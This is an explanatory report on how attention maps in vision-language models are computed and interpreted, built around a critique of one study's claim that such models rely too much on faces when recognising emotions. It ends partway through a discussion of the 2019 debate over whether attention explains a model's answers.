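# Attention maps in vision-language models and the bias toward faces in emotion recognition

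## Vision-language models, attention maps and emotion recognition

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph and the question "What emotion does this person show?", it returns a word or a paragraph. Most of these models are transformers, which represent words and pieces of the image as vectors and pass information between them through an operation called attention. Attention produces a number for each pair of vectors. Researchers can lay these numbers over the photograph as a heat map, called an attention map, which many people read as showing where the model looked. In *Anatomy of a Feeling*, Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025) used such maps and experiments on covered faces to argue that vision-language models are biased toward the face over the rest of the body when they label emotions.

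### From pixels to image tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented as a vector (a long list of numbers). To put an image in the same form, software first cuts it into small square patches. A vision encoder, usually itself a transformer, then computes a vector for each patch. Because the encoder also has attention layers, the vector for a patch of cheek already holds some information from the patches around it. A small adapter then converts these vectors to the size the language model expects, producing the image tokens.

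Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an encoder that divides an image of 224×224 pixels into a 16×16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Saim and colleagues fed a later Llama model images of 560×560 pixels, which gave 1,600 patches of the same size. Some models then merge patches. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each 2×2 block of patch vectors into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). According to *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for long inputs, an image of 896×896 pixels becomes 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in its predecessor. Each Qwen3-VL token therefore covers a square of 32×32 pixels, and the face of someone standing far from the camera may fit inside one or two such squares.

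### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and with it this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. The more closely a key matches the query, the more weight the model gives the corresponding value. Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and d is the length of a query or key.

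The model measures how well a query matches a key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides the sum by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, because scores would otherwise tend to grow with d and make training harder. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Suppose a word token's query scores 2 against a patch of mouth, 1 against a hand and 0 against a wall. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is 0.67 times the mouth's value plus 0.24 times the hand's plus 0.09 times the wall's. An attention map shows only the weights, which are computed from the queries and keys without the values.

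One such computation is called an attention head. A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, joins their outputs, and then passes every token through a small network. Each layer works on the output of the one below. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads in total. When researchers say that one token "reads from" or "attends to" another, they mean this weighted sum, not anything like a gaze.

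### Two ways to connect the image to the text

Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision by adding a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer of an already trained language model. In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, whereas in the added layers the queries come from the text tokens and the keys and values come from the image tokens. The text tokens receive image information only through these added layers.

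The other design puts the image and text into one sequence. The first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), multiplies each image vector by a single trainable matrix to move it into the space of word vectors, then places the results beside the words of the question. The language model's ordinary self-attention then processes them together. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the dominant design today. The Qwen-VL models also follow it, although the first of them used a cross-attention adapter to compress the image into a fixed number of tokens beforehand (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026).

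This difference affects how to read the maps. In a separate cross-attention layer, the softmax runs over image tokens only, so each head's weights add up to 1 within the image even when the picture is irrelevant to the word. In a shared sequence, the softmax also covers text tokens, so the image may get a small share of the total. Böhle and colleagues also point out that image tokens in a shared sequence change at every layer, while tokens that enter by separate cross-attention stay as the encoder and adapter left them. In LLaVA's deeper layers, the token at the position of a hand may therefore hold information from other patches.

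The order of tokens also matters, because in a shared sequence a token can usually attend only to the tokens before it. Google's Gemma 3 lets image tokens all attend to one another, but *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that they still cannot attend to a question that comes after the image. The image tokens are then the same whatever the user asks, so any processing specific to the question has to happen in the text tokens that follow.

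### How to make an attention map

For a single answer, a model with 1,024 heads and a sequence of 600 tokens produces 1,024 × 600 × 600 attention weights, or about 370 million. Roughly half are zero because a token cannot attend to the tokens after it. A heat map has only hundreds or thousands of cells, so reducing the weights to a map takes a series of choices.

Saim and colleagues drew a separate map for each cross-attention layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) also kept the layers separate in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) averages all layers into one map, which is easier to print but hides any change between early and late layers.

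Attention maps usually show the plain mean of all heads in a layer, which a single head can dominate. Suppose one head out of 32 puts a weight of 0.64 on a single patch, while the others spread theirs evenly over 1,600 patches. The mean for that patch is about 0.02, some thirty times the even share, so the map shows a bright spot that comes from one head. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) selects heads instead. For each word of the output, it estimates how much the word's score would drop if a head could not read from the image, and keeps the heads with the largest estimates. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of the 1,024 heads.

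Studies differ in which text tokens they use to compute attention to the image. Saim and colleagues asked "What is the emotion displayed in the image?" and averaged over all tokens, so "the" counted as much as "emotion". *Mixture of Decoding* (2025) uses only the last token of the prompt, on the grounds that it incorporates the whole question and comes right before the answer. Mann and colleagues use the answer tokens, as does *SATORI-R1* (2025).

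**How to average.** If A(l, h, i, j) is the weight that reading token i gives to image token j in head h of layer l, the simplest map is

m(j) = (1 / LHT) Σ A(l, h, i, j)

where the sum runs over L layers, H heads and T reading tokens. Some researchers clean the weights first. The COOCo recipe sets to zero all attention to the token that marks the start of the sequence, a common attention sink (a token that draws much attention while contributing little to the answer). Mann and colleagues rescale each map so that its values add up to 1, which makes maps comparable but discards how much attention the image got as a whole.

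To lay the weights back over the image, the researcher extracts those that belong to image tokens and arranges them in rows and columns. Saim and colleagues' 1,600 weights fill a 40×40 grid. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it. The researcher also chooses the colour scale. Wahba and colleagues, whose maps use gradients instead of raw weights, scale each map from its own minimum to its own maximum. If an attention map is scaled this way, its brightest patch looks equally bright whether it received half of the attention or a hundredth.

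Two groups could thus publish different maps of the same model answering the same question, and neither would have made a mistake.

### What a map would have to show

Mann and colleagues observe that people often treat attention maps as showing what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more careful. They treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, one that needs to be tested. They distinguish two qualities an explanation can have.

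Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what actually drove the answer, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people. A driver who missed a turn but says she wanted to avoid the traffic gives a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer wouldn't need the explanation. An attention map that highlights a smile convinces people partly because they would have looked at the smile themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

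A region of the input is necessary if removing it changes the model's answer, and sufficient if it alone yields that answer. A region can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, if a smile and a pair of raised arms in a photograph would each lead a model to answer "happiness" on its own, covering just one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned these ideas into scores for text models in *ERASER*. Their "comprehensiveness" score, which is close to necessity, measures how much the probability of the model's original answer drops when the supposed evidence is removed. If the probability of "happiness" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the highlighted words, the score is 0.6. Their sufficiency measure keeps only the evidence and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. They warn that an explanation can agree with human opinion but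 cite evidence the model did not rely on.

### The emotion task

In Saim and colleagues' version of emotion recognition, the model gets a picture of a person and must return one of seven labels. Six come from the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The seventh is neutral.

The correct answers come from three image datasets. HECO has 9,385 pictures of people in natural settings, labelled with Ekman's six emotions plus peace and excitement. Saim and colleagues changed peace to neutral and excitement to happiness. EMOTIC has 23,571 everyday scenes and 26 categories, and one person can have several labels at once. The team mapped these categories onto the seven labels and kept one dominant emotion for each person. BESST has 1,129 studio photographs of people with covered faces who were told to pose an emotion.

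The labels in HECO and EMOTIC are the judgements of observers looking at a picture, and those in BESST are the instructions given to the people who posed, so none of them records what the person felt. A model that scores well has matched the observers or recovered the instruction. Observers presumably use a face when they can see one, so the answers that count as correct may themselves depend partly on faces.

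The usual score is macro F1. For an emotion such as anger, precision is the share of the model's "anger" answers that match the recorded label, and recall is the share of pictures recorded as anger that the model labels as anger. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the unweighted average of F1 over all the categories, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. For example, in a test with 90 happy pictures and 10 disgusted ones, a model that always answers "happiness" is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is about 95 for happiness and 0 for disgust, so its macro F1 is about 47.

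### Two meanings of a bias toward faces

A model can be biased toward faces in two ways. The first is face preference, where the face gets a larger share of the attention than of the image area. If a face fills 80 of 1,600 image tokens (5%) and receives 30% of the model's attention to the image, it gets six times its share. An attention map can show this directly, though the result depends on how the map was made. The second is face over-reliance, where the model's answer depends on the face more than the information in the face warrants, usually because the model neglects body cues it could have used.

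A preference for faces in attention maps does not establish that a model over-relies on them. A large attention weight means that a head read a lot from a token, but the model's answer may not have depended on it. Even if the answer did depend on the face, that dependence may not be excessive, just as it is reasonable for someone checking the time to look at the clock far more than its share of the wall. Area is therefore a weak standard of comparison, especially when most of a picture is grass or sky. To show over-reliance, an experimenter needs pictures in which the body offers usable evidence, and has to find that the model answers worse than that evidence allows because it depends on the face.

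A model could also rely too much on the face without its attention map showing a preference for it. It could spread its attention evenly over the whole person but draw its answer almost entirely from the value vectors at the mouth, and so get every picture wrong in which the posture contradicts the smile.

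## The attention maps that showed a preference for faces

Saim and colleagues mapped the attention of one of the models they tested, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The model, whose weights Meta publishes, is fairly cheap to run and used by many other researchers. Outsiders cannot map the attention of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest in most of the tests, because Google does not release its weights. Gemma 3, the third model in the main comparison, has public weights, but Saim and colleagues did not map its attention.

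### From photograph to heat map

The team resized each photograph to 560×560 pixels and ran it through the network once with the question "What is the emotion displayed in the image?" In each cross-attention layer, they averaged the weights over all tokens and all heads to get one number for each of the 1,600 patches.

Eight of the model's 40 layers are cross-attention layers (3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38), each with 32 heads. One photograph yields eight maps, one for each of these layers.

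Resizing kept the maps simple but made them coarse. The model's software normally cuts a large photograph into up to four tiles. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives 6,404 image tokens for a 720p photograph and 1,601 for a small one. Fitting the whole photograph into one tile avoids seams but shrinks the faces. In a photograph of 1280×720 pixels, a face 100 pixels wide and 100 high shrinks to about 44 by 78. It covers three patches by five or six, and the mouth fits into one or two. Any finding about mouths therefore has to come from pictures in which the face fills much of the frame.

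Lee and colleagues give a figure of 1,601 tokens, one more than the number of patches in a 40×40 grid. The extra token summarizes the whole tile, and the encoder places it before the patches. Saim and colleagues write that they took the first 1,600 tokens. If they did so literally, the summary token is in the top left corner of each map and every patch is one cell away from its true place. This would hardly matter for a face, but it could matter for a mouth one patch wide.

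### What the team saw

When the face was visible, Saim and colleagues found a strong preference for it, above all the mouth, in layers 13 to 28. Four of the eight maps fall in that range.

There is some reason to focus on the middle layers. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, a larger model of the same design with 100 layers. With only the cross-attention layers from 10 to 65 switched on, the model's overall score on general visual questions was 103.5% of the full model's. With only the remaining cross-attention layers on, it was 39.5%. The equivalent range in the 11B model would be about layers 4 to 26, which overlaps with most of the range where Saim and colleagues saw the preference for faces.

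They then covered the faces and saw two patterns. In some pictures, attention stayed on the covered area and its immediate surroundings. In others, it left the face, but they saw no increase on the body. They write that attention outside the face stayed "at baseline levels", about where it had been when the face was visible, and conclude that the model fails to compensate for the loss of the face.

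The published support for all this is thin. The paper prints maps from layer 13 for photographs from HECO, a dataset of people in natural settings, and only describes the other layers. Saim and colleagues do not state how many photographs they mapped or how they chose which ones to print. They do not report the share of attention that went to the face or correct for the face's area. The version in the *Findings of EMNLP 2025*, the proceedings of a conference on language processing, has the same text on attention and no additional maps. In the study's public code repository, cincynlp's *ELENA*, the attention script takes a single image and saves its maps to a folder. The instructions mention no scores for regions, and the stored model outputs are text from Gemini.

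So the finding is an informed visual impression. It may well be right about visible faces, since a bright mouth on a dark map is hard to miss. The claim about baseline levels is shakier because it depends on comparing amounts between two heat maps, and people are bad at judging amounts from colour.

### How to measure a face preference

The team already had most of what they needed to put numbers on the maps. They had run a face detector to decide where to put the covers, and it returned a box for every face. They had also used the body boxes supplied with the datasets to match people to emotion labels. With a face box and a body box laid over the 40×40 grid, the calculation is a division:

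density ratio = share of attention ÷ share of patches

A ratio of 1 means that a region gets as much attention as it would if the model spread its attention evenly over the image. The numbers in this table are invented and represent one photograph and one layer.

| Region | Share of patches | Share of attention | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 8% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Body without the face | 30% | 24% | 0.8 |
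| Everything else | 62% | 52% | 0.84 |

The face and the body receive the same total attention here, but each face patch receives 3.75 times as much as each body patch. The map would therefore show a bright face and a dim body, even though comparing the totals would show no preference between them. The body also receives slightly less attention per patch than the background. In real data, a body box would include some wall or grass between the arms and legs, which would pull the body's ratio toward that of the background.

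Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, use nearly the same measure for ordinary objects such as cars and plates. They take the attention that goes from the word naming the object to the image, and split it into the share inside the object's outline and the share outside. Dividing each share by its number of patches gives an inside density and an outside density, which are equal when attention is uniform. For the invented face, the inside density is 0.24/128, or about 0.0019, and the outside density is 0.76/1,472, or about 0.0005. They also combine the two into one number:

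p = inside density / (inside density + outside density)

Uniform attention gives p = 0.5. The invented face gets 0.78 and the invented body 0.42. The density ratio compares a region with the whole image, and p compares it with the rest of the image, so the two measures always agree on whether a region gets more or less attention than it would under uniform attention.

Veikherman and colleagues also found that attention density was much better at showing where an object was than which properties it had. They trained simple classifiers on the densities from all layers and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers using attention from the object's name separated the object's region from the rest of the picture almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.96 for Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA, classifiers using attention from words such as "yellow" or "glass" scored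 0.83 for colour, 0.78 for material and 0.69 for shape, whereas a classifier based on the contents of the image tokens scored 0.97, 0.97 and 0.91.

By analogy, a bright mouth on an attention map is better evidence that the model located the mouth than that it detected a smile. The analogy is loose because the question used for the emotion maps doesn't name a body part. If attention is still concentrated on the mouth, something other than the wording must be the cause.

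Emotion research has also measured attention by region. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025), which studies models that take both sound and video, divides each head's total attention to audio tokens by its total attention to visual tokens. A layer counts as biased when its ratio passes a threshold. The same division would work for face and body tokens, though it uses totals, and it would give exactly 1 for the invented photograph above.

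### Where attention goes when it leaves a covered face

In this model, each head's attention weights over the image add up to 1, so any attention the face loses must go elsewhere. If the face lost a large share, that share must have gone to the summary token, the background, or both. Any gain in the background may have been spread too thinly to see.

The second possibility is easy to underrate. Suppose covering the face in the invented photograph cuts its share of attention from 24% to 8%, and the other 16 points spread over the rest of the image in proportion to what each part already had. The body's share then rises by a fifth, from 24% to about 29%, and its density ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.97. But an average body patch only goes from 0.050% to 0.061% of the total. On a colour scale that tops out at 0.19%, the old average for a face patch, the body patch moves from 27% to 32% of the way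 up, and most people would call the body regions in the two maps identical.

If the software instead scales each map to its own maximum, the error can go in the opposite direction. Once the bright face patches are gone, the body looks brighter even if attention to it has not increased. Saim and colleagues do not state which scale they used.

None of this shows that the body gained attention. The description would also fit a model that moved 16 points of attention to the sky, which would be a real failure to compensate. A table of attention shares before and after covering would distinguish these cases.

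### The cover is an object too

YuNet, the face detector, returned a box for each face, and the team filled the box with one flat colour. This left a hard-edged rectangle over each face. A model may attend to the rectangle because it looks out of place in a photograph, regardless of what it covers.

A control picture with the face visible and an identical rectangle on a bare wall would test this. If the rectangle on the wall draws a density ratio of 2.0 and the one over the face draws 2.1 (both figures are hypothetical), nearly all of the "persistent" attention to the face is attention to the rectangle. If the wall rectangle draws 0.9, the original reading looks much more plausible. A rectangle over the torso would also be useful, because it is equally out of place but is on the person. Saim and colleagues report no control of this kind.

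Position may also explain part of the preference for faces. Photographers tend to put faces in the upper middle of the frame, and a model trained on their pictures may have learned to attend more to that area. Measuring attention to the same cells in photographs without people would show how much of the preference comes from location alone.

Saim and colleagues treat attention to a covered face as an attempt to get information from a place that no longer has any. The pixels there are blank, but the token may still hold information because the encoder mixes it between patches. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.2 joins features from several encoder layers to form the keys and values for cross-attention. A token at the position of a covered mouth could therefore hold something about the neck, the shoulders or a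 raised hand nearby. Some of the attention also stayed on the "immediate surroundings" of the cover, which include parts of the body that show how someone holds their head.

### Whether the question made any difference

All the maps use the same question. Maps of the same photographs for a question unrelated to people, such as "What colour is the floor?", would help show whether the face preference is specific to emotion recognition. If the face had a density ratio of 3.0 for the emotion question and 2.8 for the floor question (these numbers are also invented), the model would be attending to faces whatever the user asks.

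Lee and colleagues give a reason to suspect something like this. They studied the instruction-tuned version of the same model to make it run more efficiently. For a 384×384 image, they summed the attention weights over heads and found that the same small set of image tokens received most of the attention from all the text tokens. The pattern stayed "remarkably stable" from one cross-attention layer to the next.

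They used this to drop image tokens that received little attention in layer 3, the first cross-attention layer. The model scored 72.6 on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, with all the image tokens and 71.4 with about 41% of them. Dropping half the tokens at random lowered the score to 67.0. So the tokens selected at layer 3 were good enough for the seven cross-attention layers after it.

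Lee and colleagues compared words within a prompt, but they did not try different questions on the same picture or check whether the favoured tokens lay on faces. Still, if "the" and "emotion" attend to nearly the same patches, a map averaged over both has little to do with emotion specifically.

Their result is also hard to reconcile with the layer range. If attention barely changes between layers, a preference visible in layers 13 to 28 should also appear in layers 3, 8, 33 and 38, but Saim and colleagues single out the middle layers. Both could be right if the few strongest tokens stay fixed while the weaker ones shift. Face shares for each of the eight layers would settle the question.

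### One model and an "architectural limitation"

Saim and colleagues describe what they saw in Llama-3.2-11B, but in the abstract they generalise it to a persistent facial bias in "contemporary models". In the attention analysis, they first write only that the behaviour "could explain" the lower scores with covered faces. A few lines later, they end the analysis by calling it an "architectural limitation" that explains those scores.

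A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, but how the model uses them depends on weights learned in training. The attention formula allows a text token to put most of its attention weight on a clenched fist if the token's query matches the fist's key. If Llama-3.2-11B rarely does this, the cause seems more likely to be its training data than its architecture, because captions probably mention smiles far more often than shoulders.

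Separate cross-attention layers are also not the usual design. Models such as LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 place image tokens in the text sequence instead, so they may not share a limitation of those layers. To attribute the face preference to the architecture, researchers would have to train both designs on the same data and find the preference in only one, or find it in many models that share a design and not in others.

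Two things in the study count against the phrase. The same model scored higher on covered faces when the team gave it a longer prompt about bodily expression, and a prompt cannot change an architecture. Saim and colleagues also warn, in an appendix on dataset quality, that models may do badly "not due to architectural limitations" but because many of the pictures contain no clear bodily expression, so people would struggle with them too.

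The maps and the scores on covered faces also come from different prompts. Saim and colleagues made the maps with the bare question, but for the scores they used longer prompts that told the model to disregard the masked areas. The maps therefore don't show how the model distributed its attention under the longer prompts. Saim and colleagues state that the longer prompt redirects attention to the body, but they base this on the body parts the model names in its text, and they drew no maps with that prompt.

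A preference for visible faces is plausible for Llama-3.2-11B on this one question. The claim that attention fails to move to the body needs quantitative evidence, and the claim about architecture needs tests on other models.

### Later work on newer models

No later study seems to have published what share of attention the face and body each receive when a model answers a question about emotion. The closest is *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML. It examines Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model that places image tokens in the text sequence.

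The researchers chose attention heads by their effect on the model before drawing any maps. They had an AI image editor make a neutral copy of each emotional photograph, keeping the rest of the content as close as possible. Comparing the model's internal vectors for the two versions gave them a direction corresponding to an emotion such as anger. They then ran the model on the neutral copy while replacing one head's output with its output from the emotional original. They counted a head as important if this swap moved the internal vectors a long way toward the emotion. For anger, they also checked the selection by switching off the chosen heads, which made the model's descriptions match the emotion much less often. Switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference.

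This selection improves on the earlier maps because an average over all heads mixes those that carry emotional information with those that do something else. Some of the important heads served all four emotions in the study and attended mostly to the image. In earlier layers, their attention covers broad areas of the scene, and from about layer 19 of 36, it narrows to specific landmarks.

A landmark could be on the face, like a mouth, or on the body, like a fist. Zhang and colleagues show example maps, but their main text doesn't report the share of attention on either region, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts a face preference in Qwen3-VL. It does suggest that any such preference might differ between early and late layers and between heads, which an average over all layers and heads would miss. They already had the heads and the neutral copies, so adding face and body boxes would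 have taken little extra work.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the models' attention with eye-tracking data from 49 people, using 200 photographs of everyday scenes with at least one visible person. The photographs are suitable for studying emotion recognition, but participants were asked to say what someone in the picture was paying attention to or to describe the scene, and neither task involves judging an emotion.

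## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

Even if measurements confirmed that Llama-3.2-11B attends mostly to faces, its answers might still depend mostly on something else. How much a token changes the answer depends on its attention weight, the information the head takes from it, and what the rest of the model does with that information. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a different kind of heat map, points out that nothing directly ties the weight to the final answer.

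### One head and four tokens

Once a head has added up its weighted values, the model multiplies the sum by another learned matrix and adds it to the vector of the token it is updating. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, combine this last matrix with the value matrix into a single matrix W. The contribution of image token j to text token i is then

c(i, j) = α(i, j) · x(j) · W

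where α(i, j) is the attention weight and x(j) is the image token's vector when it enters the layer. An attention map shows only α.

Each token's contribution is a vector that can push the model toward some words and away from others. This invented example has one head and four tokens. The value column shows how far each token's value would push the model toward the word "fear" if the token had an attention weight of 1.

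| Token | Attention weight | Value toward "fear" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Hand | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Sink | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.38 |

The hand contributes five times as much as the face, although it receives only a third as much attention. On a heat map, the face would be three times as bright as the hand, so most people would conclude that the attention head's evidence of fear came from the face.

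A token can have a large attention weight but little influence because its weight depends on its key, which the model computes separately from its value. Training presumably teaches the model, to some extent, to give large weights to tokens with useful values, since a head that gave them to useless values would do little to reduce the model's errors. But the attention formula doesn't require a token with a large weight to have a useful value.

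A token's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. If the face were masked from the head, the softmax would spread its 0.6 over the other tokens in proportion to their weights. The hand would get 0.5 and the background and the sink 0.25 each, and the push toward "fear" would rise from 0.38 to 0.80. The face added a little to the push, but its weight left less for the hand. Wahba and colleagues account for this when they estimate how much a head matters, by comparing each token's effect with the head's weighted average, which is 0.38 here. A token below the average counts against the word.

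### Attention sinks

Kang and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention map for a word often has bright patches unrelated to that word. In one photograph, the same irrelevant patches were bright for both "knife" and "cup". Since the word made no difference, the researchers looked for a cause in the image tokens.

They found that these tokens have extremely large values at one or two fixed positions in their vectors (1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). The token that marks the start of the text, itself a common sink, has extreme values at the same positions. LLaVA apparently inherited this from the language model it was built on. Other models also have sinks, but their extreme values are at other positions.

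Kang and colleagues turned this into a test. For a token with vector x of length D, they compute

φ(x) = max |x[d]| / √((1/D) Σ x[k]²)

where the maximum is over the sink positions d and the sum is over all D positions. The denominator is the typical size of an entry. If φ is 20 or more, the token counts as a sink. They took this threshold from a plot of 100 questions, in which the image tokens with high attention fell into two clearly separate groups. The test doesn't use the question or the content of the patch, so a researcher could apply it to a mouth as easily as to a piece of sky.

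Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks and tested the model on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Its scores hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered them a lot. They concede that the comparison isn't quite even, because they drew new random tokens at every layer. The random condition may have affected many more image tokens across the whole model than the sink condition.

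A second measurement doesn't have this problem. Kang and colleagues computed the length of the contribution vector c(i, j) for sinks and for image tokens in general. The sinks contributed far less, despite their large weights. A real model therefore shows the same pattern as the invented example, with large weights on values close to zero.

A model probably gives so much attention to tokens that contribute so little because the weights have to add up to 1. When no token is useful to a head, the head can keep its output small by putting most of its weight on a token with a negligible value. A result from Kang and colleagues fits this explanation. They moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including those in the text, to the other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that focus on the image raised accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9%, but doing it in every head left the model unable to produce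 answers, and it scored zero.

Sinks can make the density ratio of a face misleadingly low or high. In the invented photograph from the previous section, the face fills 8% of the patches and gets 24% of the attention, a density ratio of 3.0. If sinks in the sky take 30% of the attention, the face has 34% of what remains, and its ratio without them is 4.3. If instead a single sink on the cheek accounts for half of the face's 24%, the ratio without it is only 1.7. A strong sink also makes the rest of the map look dark when the software scales the colours to the brightest patch.

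A bright spot on a person may still be a sink. Kang and colleagues write that sinks are mostly in the background, but so are most image tokens. In photographs from the Pascal-VOC dataset, 90.5% of the sinks and 82.9% of all image tokens were in the background. In MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. Roughly one sink in ten or fifteen therefore lies on a labelled object, and both datasets label people.

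Nobody seems to have run this test on Llama-3.2-11B, the model behind the emotion maps. The models that Kang and colleagues examined all place image tokens in the text sequence, which Llama does not. Lee and colleagues found that the same few image tokens in the Llama model draw most of the attention from every word. Sinks would produce this pattern, but important patches could too. Keeping only the tokens with the most attention preserved nearly all of the model's score, so those tokens must include much more than sinks. The bright mouths in the emotion maps could be sinks or important patches. The clearest sign of a sink is that it stays bright whatever the word, and Saim and colleagues' average over all words hides this.

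### What happens after the head

Each head's output is one term in a long sum. If one head adds 0.38 toward "fear", another in the same layer may subtract 0.5, and later layers can reverse the result. After attention, a small network called a feed-forward network also changes each token's vector, and an attention map doesn't show this step.

In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared how attention and feed-forward networks change the token vectors in 15 open models. They measured novelty, which is high when an update adds directions the vectors did not have before or changes how many dimensions they effectively use. They also measured mixing, which is high when an update spreads each token's similarities more evenly over the other tokens.

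| Part of the layer | Novelty | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The novelty score for attention is about the same as the score from just switching the model's position encoding on and off (0.062). By this measure, attention rearranges information that is already there, and the feed-forward networks add something new. For example, attention might bring together signs of wide eyes and raised hands, and a feed-forward network might then compute from the combination that the person is afraid. But both scores describe the geometry of the vectors, not whether a particular change affected the answer.

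Xi and colleagues then replaced the attention scores in selected heads and layers with random noise. When they did this in layers 1 to 27 of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.5% on POPE and fell from 63.3% to 62.9% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. They conclude that much of the attention to images is redundant. A map of the replaced heads would show a pattern that had little effect on accuracy in these tests.

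The effect of interfering with attention heads depends heavily on which heads and layers are chosen. Xi and colleagues ranked heads by how much attention they gave to text, then replaced different bands of the ranking with noise. LLaVA-OneVision-7B normally scores 66.8% on VMC-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images. It scored 67.8% with noise in a middle band of heads in layers 21 to 27, but 30.1% with noise in all the heads of those layers. Interfering with layers 2 to 7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered its score from 48.7% to 36.3%, while interfering with layers 18 to 23 raised it to 50.7%.

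Xi and colleagues also chose their bands and layers by results on VMC-Bench, so the small gains on that test may be partly due to selection. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have many heads whose exact weights don't matter and others that are essential. Saim and colleagues average both kinds of head in their maps.

Another of their results does show some relation between attention patterns and correct answers. They took 100 questions that a model answered correctly and 100 that it got wrong, and counted strong attention links between image patches. Links involving the object in the question made up 13.1% of the total for correct answers and 4.2% for wrong ones. But the measure does not correct for object size. Larger objects cover more patches, which gives them more chances to have links, and they are probably also easier to recognise.

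### Patches that hold information from other patches

The token at the face's position, which this report has so far treated as representing the face, also holds information from other patches. An attention head can therefore read from that position and get information that came from the hand.

Suppose that 60% of the face token's content comes from the face and 40% from the hand, while the hand token's content comes entirely from the hand. With the weights from the table, the head gives 0.36 of its attention to information from the face (0.6 × 0.6) and 0.44 to information from the hand (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2). The map would still show a strong preference for the face, even though the head receives more information from the hand.

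Real encoders don't mix information in fixed percentages, and their feed-forward networks also transform it, so such simple arithmetic can't recover where it came from. Attention rollout estimates the mixing by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, but it leaves out the value vectors.

Mixing may also be less of a problem for a face that fills a quarter of the frame than for one that covers two or three patches. It is hard to tell from the architecture alone how much mixing matters in practice. Some of the best evidence comes from older text models, because researchers could compare models that mix information between words to models that don't.

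### The 2019 debate about text models

In 2019, researchers who study language models began disputing whether attention explains a model's answers. Most of the models they examined were much simpler than today's. A recurrent network processed a text in both directions and gave each word a vector that also depended on the words around it. One attention layer then combined these vectors into one, from which the model made its prediction, such as whether a film review was positive.

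In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) assumed that attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They also assumed that replacing such weights with different ones should change the prediction, because otherwise the replacements would explain it just as well.

To test the first premise, they compared the attention weights with gradients (how much the output would respond to a small change in a word) and with the effect of leaving out each word. Agreement was weak. On a scale where 0 means no agreement in ranking and 1 means perfect agreement, attention and gradients scored 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. The gradients and the effects of leaving words out generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

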